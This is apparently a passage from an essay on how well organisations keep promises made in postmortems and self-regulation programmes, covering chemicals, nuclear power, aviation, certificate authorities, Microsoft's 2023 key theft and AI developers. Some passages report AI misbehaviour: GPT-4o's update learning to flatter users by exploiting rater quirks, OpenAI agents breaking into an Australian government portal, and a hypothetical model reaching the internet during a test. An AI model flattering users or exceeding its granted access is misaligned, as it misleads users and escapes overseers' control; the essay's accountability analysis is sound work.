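AI developers often include this kind of material in postmortems. A paragraph about the company's commitment to transparency, or about how thoroughly its staff searched the logs, may improve its standing without helping anyone understand the failure. How the company found the problem can be useful information, particularly if it shows that existing monitoring missed it. Readers just need to count it separately from the cause and the fix. (The researchers also cite earlier work in which more detail about the wrongdoing itself made confessions more effective, so audiences do reward substance.)

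Results for companies are less consistent. In *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), Beldad, Laar and Hegner tested 273 Dutch participants and found that disclosing first increased trust and intentions to buy when the organisation already had a good reputation. But in the *Softening the blow* (2013) experiments, disclosing first made no difference for companies with a good reputation and considerably reduced the damage for others. It is therefore hard to predict which AI developers would benefit most from disclosing first.

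Stealing thunder may also work only when the audience isn't thinking about the company's motives. In the experiment in *Weathering the crisis* (2016), it worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Journalists and regulators who read postmortems as part of their job are presumably harder to persuade than the undergraduates in most of these samples.

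### Whether people read silence as bad news

Companies can also say nothing, and the effect seems to depend on whether anyone has accused them. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) ran two laboratory studies of declining to comment on an accusation, with participants from two countries. Silence was a poor response to accusations about integrity, because it did nothing to dispel the suspicion of guilt, and to accusations about competence, because it gave no sign that the person would improve.

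Silence is safer when no one has made an accusation. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested Grossman and Milgrom's prediction that suspicious readers will force disclosure. They used a simple game in which a sender decided whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they had no repeated feedback.

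The chain of disclosures stops if readers trust silent companies even a little too much. In the earlier example of five companies with harm scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, if readers assign a silent company a score of 60, the first three companies gain by publishing, but those at 75 and 100 do better by staying quiet. The true average for the silent companies is 87.5, so readers underestimate the harm by 27.5 points and can't discover the error from the silence alone.

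Silence is even safer for a company in the situation Dye described, where readers don't know whether there was a failure at all. People would learn how suspicious to be of silence only if they regularly found out what companies had withheld. For failures inside an AI laboratory, that usually depends on a leak or an outside investigator.

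## What industry self-regulation achieved in chemicals, pollution control, nuclear power and aviation

Other industries promised to improve their conduct long before AI developers did, and researchers have followed some of them for a decade or more, longer than a laboratory experiment could. Each of the four programmes below relied on companies or their staff to volunteer information or promise more than the law required, though none consisted of publishing postmortems. Their records give some idea of when such promises last.

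### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as emergency planning, worker safety and pollution.

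The codes required companies to act but set no targets. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that a company could meet the duty to reduce waste by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress annually and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

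King and Lenox compared members with non-members in a sample of 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They gave more weight to chemicals that trigger an emergency response at smaller spill sizes. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and line of business.

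Companies in the programme tended to pollute more than similar companies outside it, and they then reduced their relative emissions more slowly. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so many members could truthfully have reported progress. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began improving faster.

The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so King and Lenox were more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

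A bigger difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those that expected trouble cutting pollution joined for advice or for cover, the programme would look worse than it was, and if the most conscientious companies joined, it would look better. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a company joins but should have no other effect on the outcome. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study, they give the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but it shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. (It could if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana.)

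Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, researchers estimated that membership in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside it. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing more than three years of progress. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, mostly found no effect on pollution relative to plant size, with increases of 7–9% in a few specifications. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution by any particular amount.

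### A better record on accidents

The same two economists found a far more favourable result for safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Their main estimate is that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

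In the raw figures, member plants had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 and 1.12 per 100 plants a year, according to *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on their study. The large benefit comes from the model's estimate that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the non-members' rate. That benefit was significant only at the 10% level, and the estimate for fatal accidents wasn't significant. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. They estimated that even this smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

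If both sets of results are right, companies kept one part of the pledge and broke another. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation is that preventing accidents was cheaper for companies than cutting pollution and benefited them more. Accidents are expensive because of liability and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them just by focusing more on safety, with the help of workers who don't want to get hurt. The programme drew managers' attention to safety by making chief executives sign the annual report and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and because the law didn't limit many of the chemicals, a company gained little by emitting less of them.

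By the same reasoning, an AI developer should be more likely to keep a promise that also saves it money, such as a promise to improve monitoring for outages, than a promise to delay launches when testers have doubts.

### Adding outside auditors

In 2002 the trade association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. This addressed the most obvious weakness in the programme, yet researchers could find no benefit. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant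 effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. (Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this kind could easily miss a modest improvement.)

One likely reason is that certification doesn't require any particular level of emissions. Vidovic and colleagues explain in a 2013 draft of the emissions study that it covers management systems, meaning the processes by which a company sets goals and checks its progress towards them. An auditor could likewise certify the launch review board in the earlier example of decoupling without learning that it had no say over launches.

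Government rules had also expanded, from covering 13% of the programme's required activities when it began to 75% by 2002. Auditors were therefore often checking members for things that non-members had to do as well.

Certification may still work in some cases. The association modelled its scheme on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which factories certified under that standard cut pollution more than uncertified ones. A third found no link between certification and lower emissions.

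### What the programme did for the industry's reputation

Responsible Care was also supposed to improve the public's view of the industry, and it seems to have succeeded, at least among investors. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) measured how chemical companies' share prices changed in the five days after an accident at a different company, using 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the drop was about 1.1%. After Responsible Care began, it was negligible.

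Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the pattern and found no significant effect of time since the disaster. The improvement also depended on whether the accident happened at a member company. Once the programme existed, accidents at member companies did less damage to share prices in the rest of the industry, and non-members' shares benefited as much as members' did. Barnett and King think the programme worked by giving people information before and after accidents. Companies ran thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising.

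Investors therefore worried less about accidents at member companies in years when those companies did no better than others on pollution. This may have been partly justified if serious accidents were becoming rarer. But the programme improved members' reputations more broadly than it improved their conduct, and a company that publishes a good postmortem could benefit in the same way.

### Companies that report their own violations

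Responsible Care asked companies to promise improvement. In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead began offering lower penalties to companies that reported their own violations of environmental law. To get the full benefit of this Audit Policy, a company must find the violation through its own systematic checks before a regulator or a plaintiff does, report it promptly, fix it, and take steps to prevent a repeat. The EPA then waives the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation, though it can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. In terms of the earlier signalling example, the policy reduces the penalty for companies that disclose violations but not for those that conceal them.

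Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that when a company reported its own violations, regulators took this as a sign that it was policing itself well and shifted enforcement towards other companies. This trust seems to have been mostly justified, because companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve their legal compliance and environmental performance. In a 2008 version of the paper, however, they found clear improvement only at facilities with clean records, and no evidence of it at facilities with a history of problems.

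A confession might therefore identify companies that were going to improve anyway. That still helps a regulator decide whom to inspect, but it doesn't mean that confessing makes companies improve. And outsiders most need to be able to trust the promises of facilities with poor records.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. A company can expect frequent inspections without facing any particular penalty. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep the promise. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can support traditional enforcement but can't replace it.

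In the two studies, regulators rewarded disclosure with less scrutiny, but scrutiny was one of the things that made companies keep their promises. This suggests that a regulator that relaxed scrutiny too much after a candid disclosure could undermine the commitments that came with it.

Companies also chose which violations to disclose. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* summarises Pfaff and Sanchirico's (2004) study of cases from 1994 to 1999, in which over 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. Some of these matter, since fire crews may rely on a factory's report of the chemicals it stores. But the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and outsiders can't tell from a long list of disclosures whether it includes the serious violations.

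### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they feared that another accident anywhere could end the whole industry. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", a remark Barnett and King quote from Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

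INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. They spend a week or two watching people work, compare what they see with INPO's standards, and give the plant a rating from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish its reports or ratings. But at a private annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. A bad rating therefore costs a company money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of their peers.

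The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close plants backs up INPO's self-regulation. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

Peer pressure alone wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the top executives left the following year.

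Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. This verdict is more favourable than the one on Responsible Care, but the evidence for it is weaker. Every operator joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note is common in concentrated industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of those rules from INPO's.

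INPO had advantages that self-regulatory bodies in other industries may lack. King and Lenox point out that it worked with fewer companies than Responsible Care did, and that regulation limited competition between those companies. The national commission on the 2010 BP oil spill recommended INPO as a model for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies compete more and have more secrets to protect from each other. AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete at least as hard as oil companies.

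Inspections by INPO and the regulator also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Outsiders can't easily judge how well INPO did its job there, because its reports on the plant were confidential. A campaign group had sued the regulator for INPO reports it held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could keep them secret, partly so that INPO would go on sharing them.

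### Confidential reports and public investigations in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

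In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a system for reporting such near misses. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA collect the reports instead. NASA, which can't punish pilots, removes identifying details, warns the FAA and others of hazards, and publishes many of the anonymous reports.

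Pilots also get some protection for reporting incidents. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will waive the fine or suspension as long as the violation was unintentional and the pilot had reported the event within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another recent violation, and the FAA can still record that the violation happened. This policy protects individuals, whereas the EPA's mainly protects companies.

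NASA cautions that reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System can't measure how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report. It is also hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented, since flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. The best evidence that the system works comes from particular cases where reports revealed a hazard and someone removed it.

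The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates aviation accidents. Airlines and manufacturers help gather the facts, but the board does its own analysis, decides the probable cause, and publishes its findings with much of the evidence. Plaintiffs can't use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which reduces the legal risk of cooperating. Some proposals for investigating AI incidents borrow from this design.

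The board can recommend changes but can't order them. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it and give reasons if it refuses. The board then publicly grades each response as acceptable or unacceptable and keeps the recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up.

Regulators can take a long time to act on safety recommendations. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, killing 230 people, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA require changes to make the vapour in such tanks less flammable. The FAA issued its rule in 2008. During those 12 years, anyone could look up the recommendation and see that it was still open, whereas readers of a company's postmortem usually can't find out whether a promised fix is late.

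### Who could act on the information

The better programmes were all backed by pressure that the companies didn't control. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a researcher from the King and Lenox study argues that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, evaluate compliance impartially, and give members a place to negotiate new rules. In the 1990s, Responsible Care held plenty of meetings but had little outside pressure or impartial evaluation. Auditors later made its evaluations more independent, but they still evaluated management systems.

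The better programmes did not all rely on publicity. INPO keeps its ratings from the public, and NASA conceals the identity of the pilots who write to it. Both probably learn more as a result, which counts against the idea that publicity is what makes organisations change. INPO's inspectors could take a bad report to people with power over the plant, and the FAA could act on a hazard without knowing which pilot had reported it. A public postmortem reaches far more readers, but few of them have the power to act on what it reports.

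Secrecy didn't produce change by itself either. Responsible Care's annual self-assessments also went to a private body, and the trade association never used them to expel anyone. Outsiders discovered how little the programme had done about pollution only because federal law made both members and non-members report their emissions to a public database. King and Lenox say a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

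## Incident reports and repeat failures in web security, cloud computing and hospitals

Website security has a public record comparable to the chemical industry's emissions database. The firms it covers must also publish a postmortem whenever they break the rules, so outsiders can compare each postmortem with the record. Cloud companies and hospitals also write up their failures, but outsiders can check far less of what they write.

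### How certificate authorities report their errors

A certificate authority is a firm that vouches for websites' identities. When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a file in which an authority confirms that the site's encryption key belongs to that web address. The browser accepts the certificate only if the browser's maker has put the authority on a list of trusted firms, called a root store. Browsers generally let a trusted authority vouch for any address, so one careless firm could enable a criminal to impersonate almost any site.

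Certificate authorities enter their certificates in public logs that anyone can search. Log operators may only add entries, and outsiders can detect mathematically if an operator has altered or removed one. Chrome rejects certificates without proof of logging, which makes it hard for an authority to hide a faulty one. A volunteer can therefore scan millions of certificates for a missing field or an expiry date too far in the future.

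The logs don't capture every kind of error. The *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2023) from CCADB, a database that browser makers share, give the example of a fault in one method of checking that an applicant controls a web address. Certificates don't record which method the authority used, so outsiders couldn't tell which ones the fault affected.

The current version of these rules took effect in March 2026. Once an authority learns of an error, it has 72 hours to disclose it on Mozilla's public bug tracker. It must publish a full report within 14 days of that disclosure, with a timeline, the causes, and related incidents from at least the past two years, including those at other authorities. Every corrective action needs a due date, a status and a way to measure whether it worked, ideally one the public can check. If an action is delayed, the authority has three days to update the report.

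Anyone may post questions, and the authority must respond within seven days. It can ask to close the report only when it has finished every action and answered every question. If its first description of the impact was wrong, it must publish a correction and explain how the mistake happened. If the failure happens again after closure, it must file a new report. A firm that follows these rules gives the public most of what it needs to answer the four questions about each commitment. It also explains itself to a forum that can question it, as Bovens's definition requires.

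The rules also give auditors a more useful job than they had in Responsible Care, where they certified management systems. CCADB asks them to judge whether an authority stated the causes of an incident fairly and whether its corrective actions make a repeat less likely. For audit periods beginning on or after January 15, 2027, auditors will also have to disclose how they chose their samples, according to the CA/Browser Forum, the industry's standards body.

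Late paperwork counts as an incident for certificate authorities. In January 2026, the Chinese certificate authority CFCA filed an incident report because it had submitted an earlier one 14 days late. In the new report, *CFCA*, songxinlei attributed the delay to a misunderstanding of the rules.

None of this proves that public reporting reduces errors. Mozilla (2024) sorted 79 compliance incidents by type and found that most involved certificates that authorities should not have issued in that form. But a rising count could mean more mistakes or better detection, and there is no obvious comparison group because all the trusted authorities follow much the same rules. CCADB advises readers to give more weight to the quality of a firm's reports than to their number.

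### How Entrust lost the browsers' trust

A certificate authority that finds a faulty certificate normally has to cancel it within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. Customers dislike this because they have to install a replacement at short notice. If the authority misses the deadline, it must file a separate report. Mozilla's *CA/Responding To An Incident* requires the authority to explain in detail in that report how meeting the deadline would have harmed others, and to include steps that should prevent or reduce future delays.

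Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, missed such deadlines in 2020 and then promised to meet future ones. The promise was specific, and anyone could check it against public records. In March 2024 Entrust discovered that more than 26,000 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policies, and it broke its promise by again leaving many of them in use for too long. In May, Mozilla asked Entrust to account for this and several other recent incidents, and Entrust's answers did not satisfy many of the people following the case.

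On June 27, 2024, *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) described persistent problems at Entrust going back to 2020. A few hours later, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Entrust had repeatedly broken the rules over six years, had not kept its promises to improve, and had made no "tangible, measurable progress" after publishing its incident reports. Google was therefore punishing Entrust partly for failing to follow through on its own postmortems.

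Chrome's block applied to Entrust certificates issued after November 11, 2024. Older ones kept working until they expired, which gave customers time to find another supplier. Apple's cut-off date was November 15 and Mozilla's was November 30, according to DigiCert, a competitor seeking Entrust's customers. Early in 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to another competitor, Sectigo.

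This was a harsh penalty for a problem that began with a missing link, which no attacker is known to have exploited. But a certificate authority's business depends on its reliability, and Google said the pattern had damaged confidence in Entrust's "competence, reliability, and integrity". Google runs its own certificate authority, so it had a possible commercial motive. Apple and Mozilla, which don't compete for Entrust's customers, reached the same decision.

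The case is good evidence that a forum can read postmortems closely, keep track of the promises in them and impose a serious penalty. It is weaker evidence that the threat of a penalty makes firms improve, because Google acted only after six years and Entrust left the business instead of reforming.

In 2025 Google dropped two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) set August 1 as the start of the block. Its explanation, quoted in The Stack's *Untrusted Chrome to warn over certs from Taiwanese Hungarian CAs*, repeats almost word for word the reasons Google gave for dropping Entrust, including unmet commitments. These cases suggest that a firm can publish incident reports for years, under detailed rules, and still not fix what it says it will fix. They don't prove that other firms ignored the warning from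 the Entrust decision, because some of the failures may have predated it.

### Why AI has no equivalent

AI developers have no public log of errors. Web certificates are public by design and contain no secrets, so certificate authorities lose little by publishing all of them. Chatbot conversations, by contrast, are often private, and a model's behaviour in an internal test may leave no trace outside the company. Outsiders can query a released model, but the developer may have changed it since the failure.

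People may also find it harder to agree on what counts as an error in a chatbot than in a web certificate. A certificate either contains the required link or doesn't, but people can reasonably disagree about when a chatbot's encouragement becomes flattery. No group of companies has the power over AI developers that browser makers have over certificate authorities. An app store could remove a chatbot, but there is no shared list of trusted AI developers with published rules for staying on it.

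AI developers can take much longer to disclose an incident than certificate authorities are allowed. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency in June 2026, and that OpenAI learned of this in August. Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI first told the government on September 10, in a message to a general inbox. That was at least ten days after OpenAI found out, whereas a certificate authority would have had three days to disclose the incident publicly.

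So the certificate system is best understood as a demanding standard that voluntary AI postmortems don't meet. We can infer from its record only that developers without logs, deadlines or a gatekeeper probably don't keep their promises any more reliably than firms that have all three.

### Microsoft's mistaken explanation

Microsoft's position in 2023 was closer to that of an AI developer, because outsiders could not inspect most of the evidence. In May and June that year, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, including the accounts of the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code Microsoft uses to issue digital passes to logged-in users, and used it to forge passes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw allowed the hackers to use it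 on government and corporate mailboxes too.

On September 6, Microsoft published *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), which explained how the hackers had probably got the key. According to Microsoft, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory (a crash dump). A software flaw left the key in the snapshot, which staff then moved to a less protected network for debugging. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that network. Microsoft admitted it had no logs of the theft, but called this "the most probable mechanism" and said its technical investigation had concluded.

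Microsoft had never found a snapshot with the key in it. Most public knowledge of this comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government set up the board in 2022, with members from federal agencies and private companies, to study major cyber incidents. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate. It also told the board early in the review that the errors were "not material".

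The board kept asking when Microsoft would correct the post. Microsoft replied at one point that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. It published a correction on March 12, 2024, more than six months after the original post, as the board was concluding its review. The board objected that customers had spent those months believing that Microsoft knew how the key was stolen. Neither the customers nor Microsoft could be sure that the company had closed the gap the thieves had used.

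Microsoft could have withdrawn the claim without offering a new one, and its original post had told readers that the investigation was over. The company did have some reason to wait, since it was still investigating 46 hypotheses and a second wrong explanation might have been worse than the first.

In its correction, Microsoft first listed what hadn't changed, starting with its "leading hypothesis" that operational errors had let the key out of the secure environment. It then said plainly that it had not found a snapshot containing the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, by contrast, reported that Microsoft no longer considered the snapshot theory more probable than the alternatives.

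The error also changes how we should read the fixes. Microsoft's September post listed four improvements:

1. It corrected the flaw that let the key into snapshots.
2. It got better at preventing and detecting keys in snapshots.
3. It improved its scans for keys on the debugging network.
4. It released software that checks which kind of account a key is for.

Only the fourth dealt with a weakness that the hackers had certainly used. The other three may have been worth doing, but they addressed a route that nobody had shown the hackers took. Checking whether the company did what it said could give a good result for all four, so a reader also needs to ask how well the company has established the cause.

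Outsiders found some problems without help. Researchers at the security company Wiz concluded that the stolen key could have worked on many more kinds of application than Microsoft had first reported. But outsiders had no way to discover that Microsoft had never found the snapshot it described. The board learned this by interviewing Microsoft, which answered candidly four months before it told the public. A correction like this deserves less credit than one a company makes unprompted, and that distinction also matters when judging Anthropic's revised account of its models' intrusions.

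### What Microsoft changed, and what happened to the board

The most important fix was to retire old signing keys. Microsoft used to replace its consumer signing keys by hand, but it stopped altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023. The board concluded that the key would have been useless to the hackers if Microsoft had kept replacing keys, automated the process, or set up alerts for old ones.

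In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved its signing keys into security hardware that replaces them automatically, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* connected the change with the board's criticism. Automatic replacement is a good fix for a company that doesn't know how a key was stolen, because it limits the damage whatever the method. By April 2025, Microsoft had also moved one of its two signing services to more isolated machines. Even then, its head of security described the changes as a defence against methods that "we suspect the actor used", in a post quoted by The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025).

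Microsoft has kept publishing follow-ups under its Secure Future Initiative (SFI), the security programme it announced in November 2023. It said in an earlier progress report that five of its 28 objectives were nearing completion and 11 had made significant progress. The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three nearing completion and 12 with significant progress.

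Microsoft kept publishing these reports long after press coverage had faded, and it disclosed that it had finished only three objectives after more than two and a half years. Both facts suggest that it wanted to do more than calm its customers. But Microsoft sets the objectives and grades itself, and an outsider can't tell what "significant progress" means.

It is hard to say how much of this the board caused. Microsoft had intended to automate the consumer keys before the theft, and it launched the Secure Future Initiative months before the board reported. The board's clearest effect is the corrected blog post.

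The board couldn't follow up because the acting secretary of homeland security ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into nine American telecommunications companies. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any successors to have to restart the inquiry, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). In May, senators asked the department to bring the board back (Office of Senator Warner, 2025).

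By late 2026, members of Congress wanted a similar body to cover AI. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September to create a board that, unlike the old one, could subpoena witnesses. Johnson reports that the board would also examine near misses. Like American aviation investigators, it would not assign legal fault. In *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on another proposal in November.

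### Weak and strong corrective actions

One company's experience can't show how often fixes fail. For *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi and colleagues (2016) collected news reports and public postmortems on 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. Faulty upgrades, network failures and software bugs were among the most common causes they could identify. But they did not track whether companies kept individual promises, so a recurring cause might reflect broken promises, poor fixes or the difficulty of running large systems.

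Research on hospitals addresses the question more directly. After a patient suffers serious harm, a hospital may carry out a root cause analysis. A team reconstructs what happened, looks for underlying causes and proposes changes. The process is much like an engineering postmortem and is usually confidential.

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 root cause analyses from eight years at one large American teaching hospital. Only 106 of them included proposed solutions, 731 in total. Of these, 20% were training, 19.6% were changes to a process and 15.2% reinforced an existing policy. Several types of event, such as surgeons leaving an object inside a patient, kept happening even though teams had analysed them before.

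Kellogg and colleagues concluded that the hospital relied too much on weak actions. The term comes from a ranking that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed for its hospitals. It ranks fixes by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The table shows the ranking applied to a hospital and to an invented AI failure, in which a model reaches the open internet during a security test.

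| Strength | How it works | In a hospital | After the AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Relies on memory and care | Retrain nurses, issue a new policy | Remind engineers to check network settings |
| Intermediate | Helps people notice or avoid a mistake | Introduce a checklist, add staff | Add an alert for outside connections |
| Strong | Makes the mistake difficult or impossible | Use tubes that fit only the right device | Run tests on machines with no route to the internet |

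Weak actions are popular partly because they are cheap and easy to finish. A hospital can train every nurse in a month and record the action as complete, while redesigning its equipment might take years. A company could likewise promise only weak actions and truthfully report that it had completed them all. People who follow up on a postmortem should therefore check how strong each action is as well as whether the company completed it.

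The study is limited to one hospital, and Kellogg and colleagues didn't test whether events recurred less often after strong actions than after weak ones. Two events of the same type can also have different causes. The ranking of actions is based more on engineering experience than on trials, and a strong action aimed at the wrong cause won't help. Repeats are also easier to recognise in hospitals, which perform similar procedures for years, than at an AI developer that replaces its model every few months.

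Still, the ranking is useful for reading AI postmortems, because outsiders can apply it on the day a company publishes one. Further training is a technical change, but it probably belongs nearer the weak end because it makes bad behaviour less likely without ruling it out. A new test before launch is stronger, but it depends on managers acting on the result, and OpenAI's managers launched the sycophantic model despite testers' doubts. A rule that automatically blocks the launch of any model that fails the test would be stronger still, provided managers couldn't waive it.

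## Promises made after chatbot failures at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has promised something close to such a rule. In May 2025, after withdrawing the update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, it committed to blocking launches over a model's behaviour even when other measurements looked good. xAI and Anthropic also made promises after chatbot failures that year. Enough time has passed to ask the four questions about each promise.

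### OpenAI's flattering update

During training, OpenAI has a model write responses and scores them with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a model can learn to exploit "quirks in the human evaluators" without giving better answers.

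The update combined the ratings with other changes, including some to how ChatGPT used its memory of each user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In its first post, a few days earlier, OpenAI had explained more simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it didn't mention the testers who had found the model slightly off. It promised to refine its training techniques, build "more guardrails" and keep expanding its tests, but these promises were so general that no later fact could show it had broken them. OpenAI also promised to let users choose between several default personalities, which it did when it released GPT-5 that August. Anyone with an account could confirm this, but a choice of personalities would not have stopped the April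 launch.

The second post covered the launch decision. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch, and it had no launch test for sycophancy. It therefore had to weigh the testers' unease against good scores and positive feedback from trial users, and it chose to launch.

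OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations. It said it would let volunteers try models early, but only "in some cases", so it could keep that promise by doing almost nothing.

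The promise to block launches is the most important of these and the hardest to check. OpenAI listed the kinds of problem that count, but set no threshold and didn't specify who decides. Its managers could already have held back the April update, and under the new process they are still expected to weigh "both quantitative and qualitative signals". If they now weigh them better, outsiders probably won't find out, because a company has little reason to announce a model it decided not to release.

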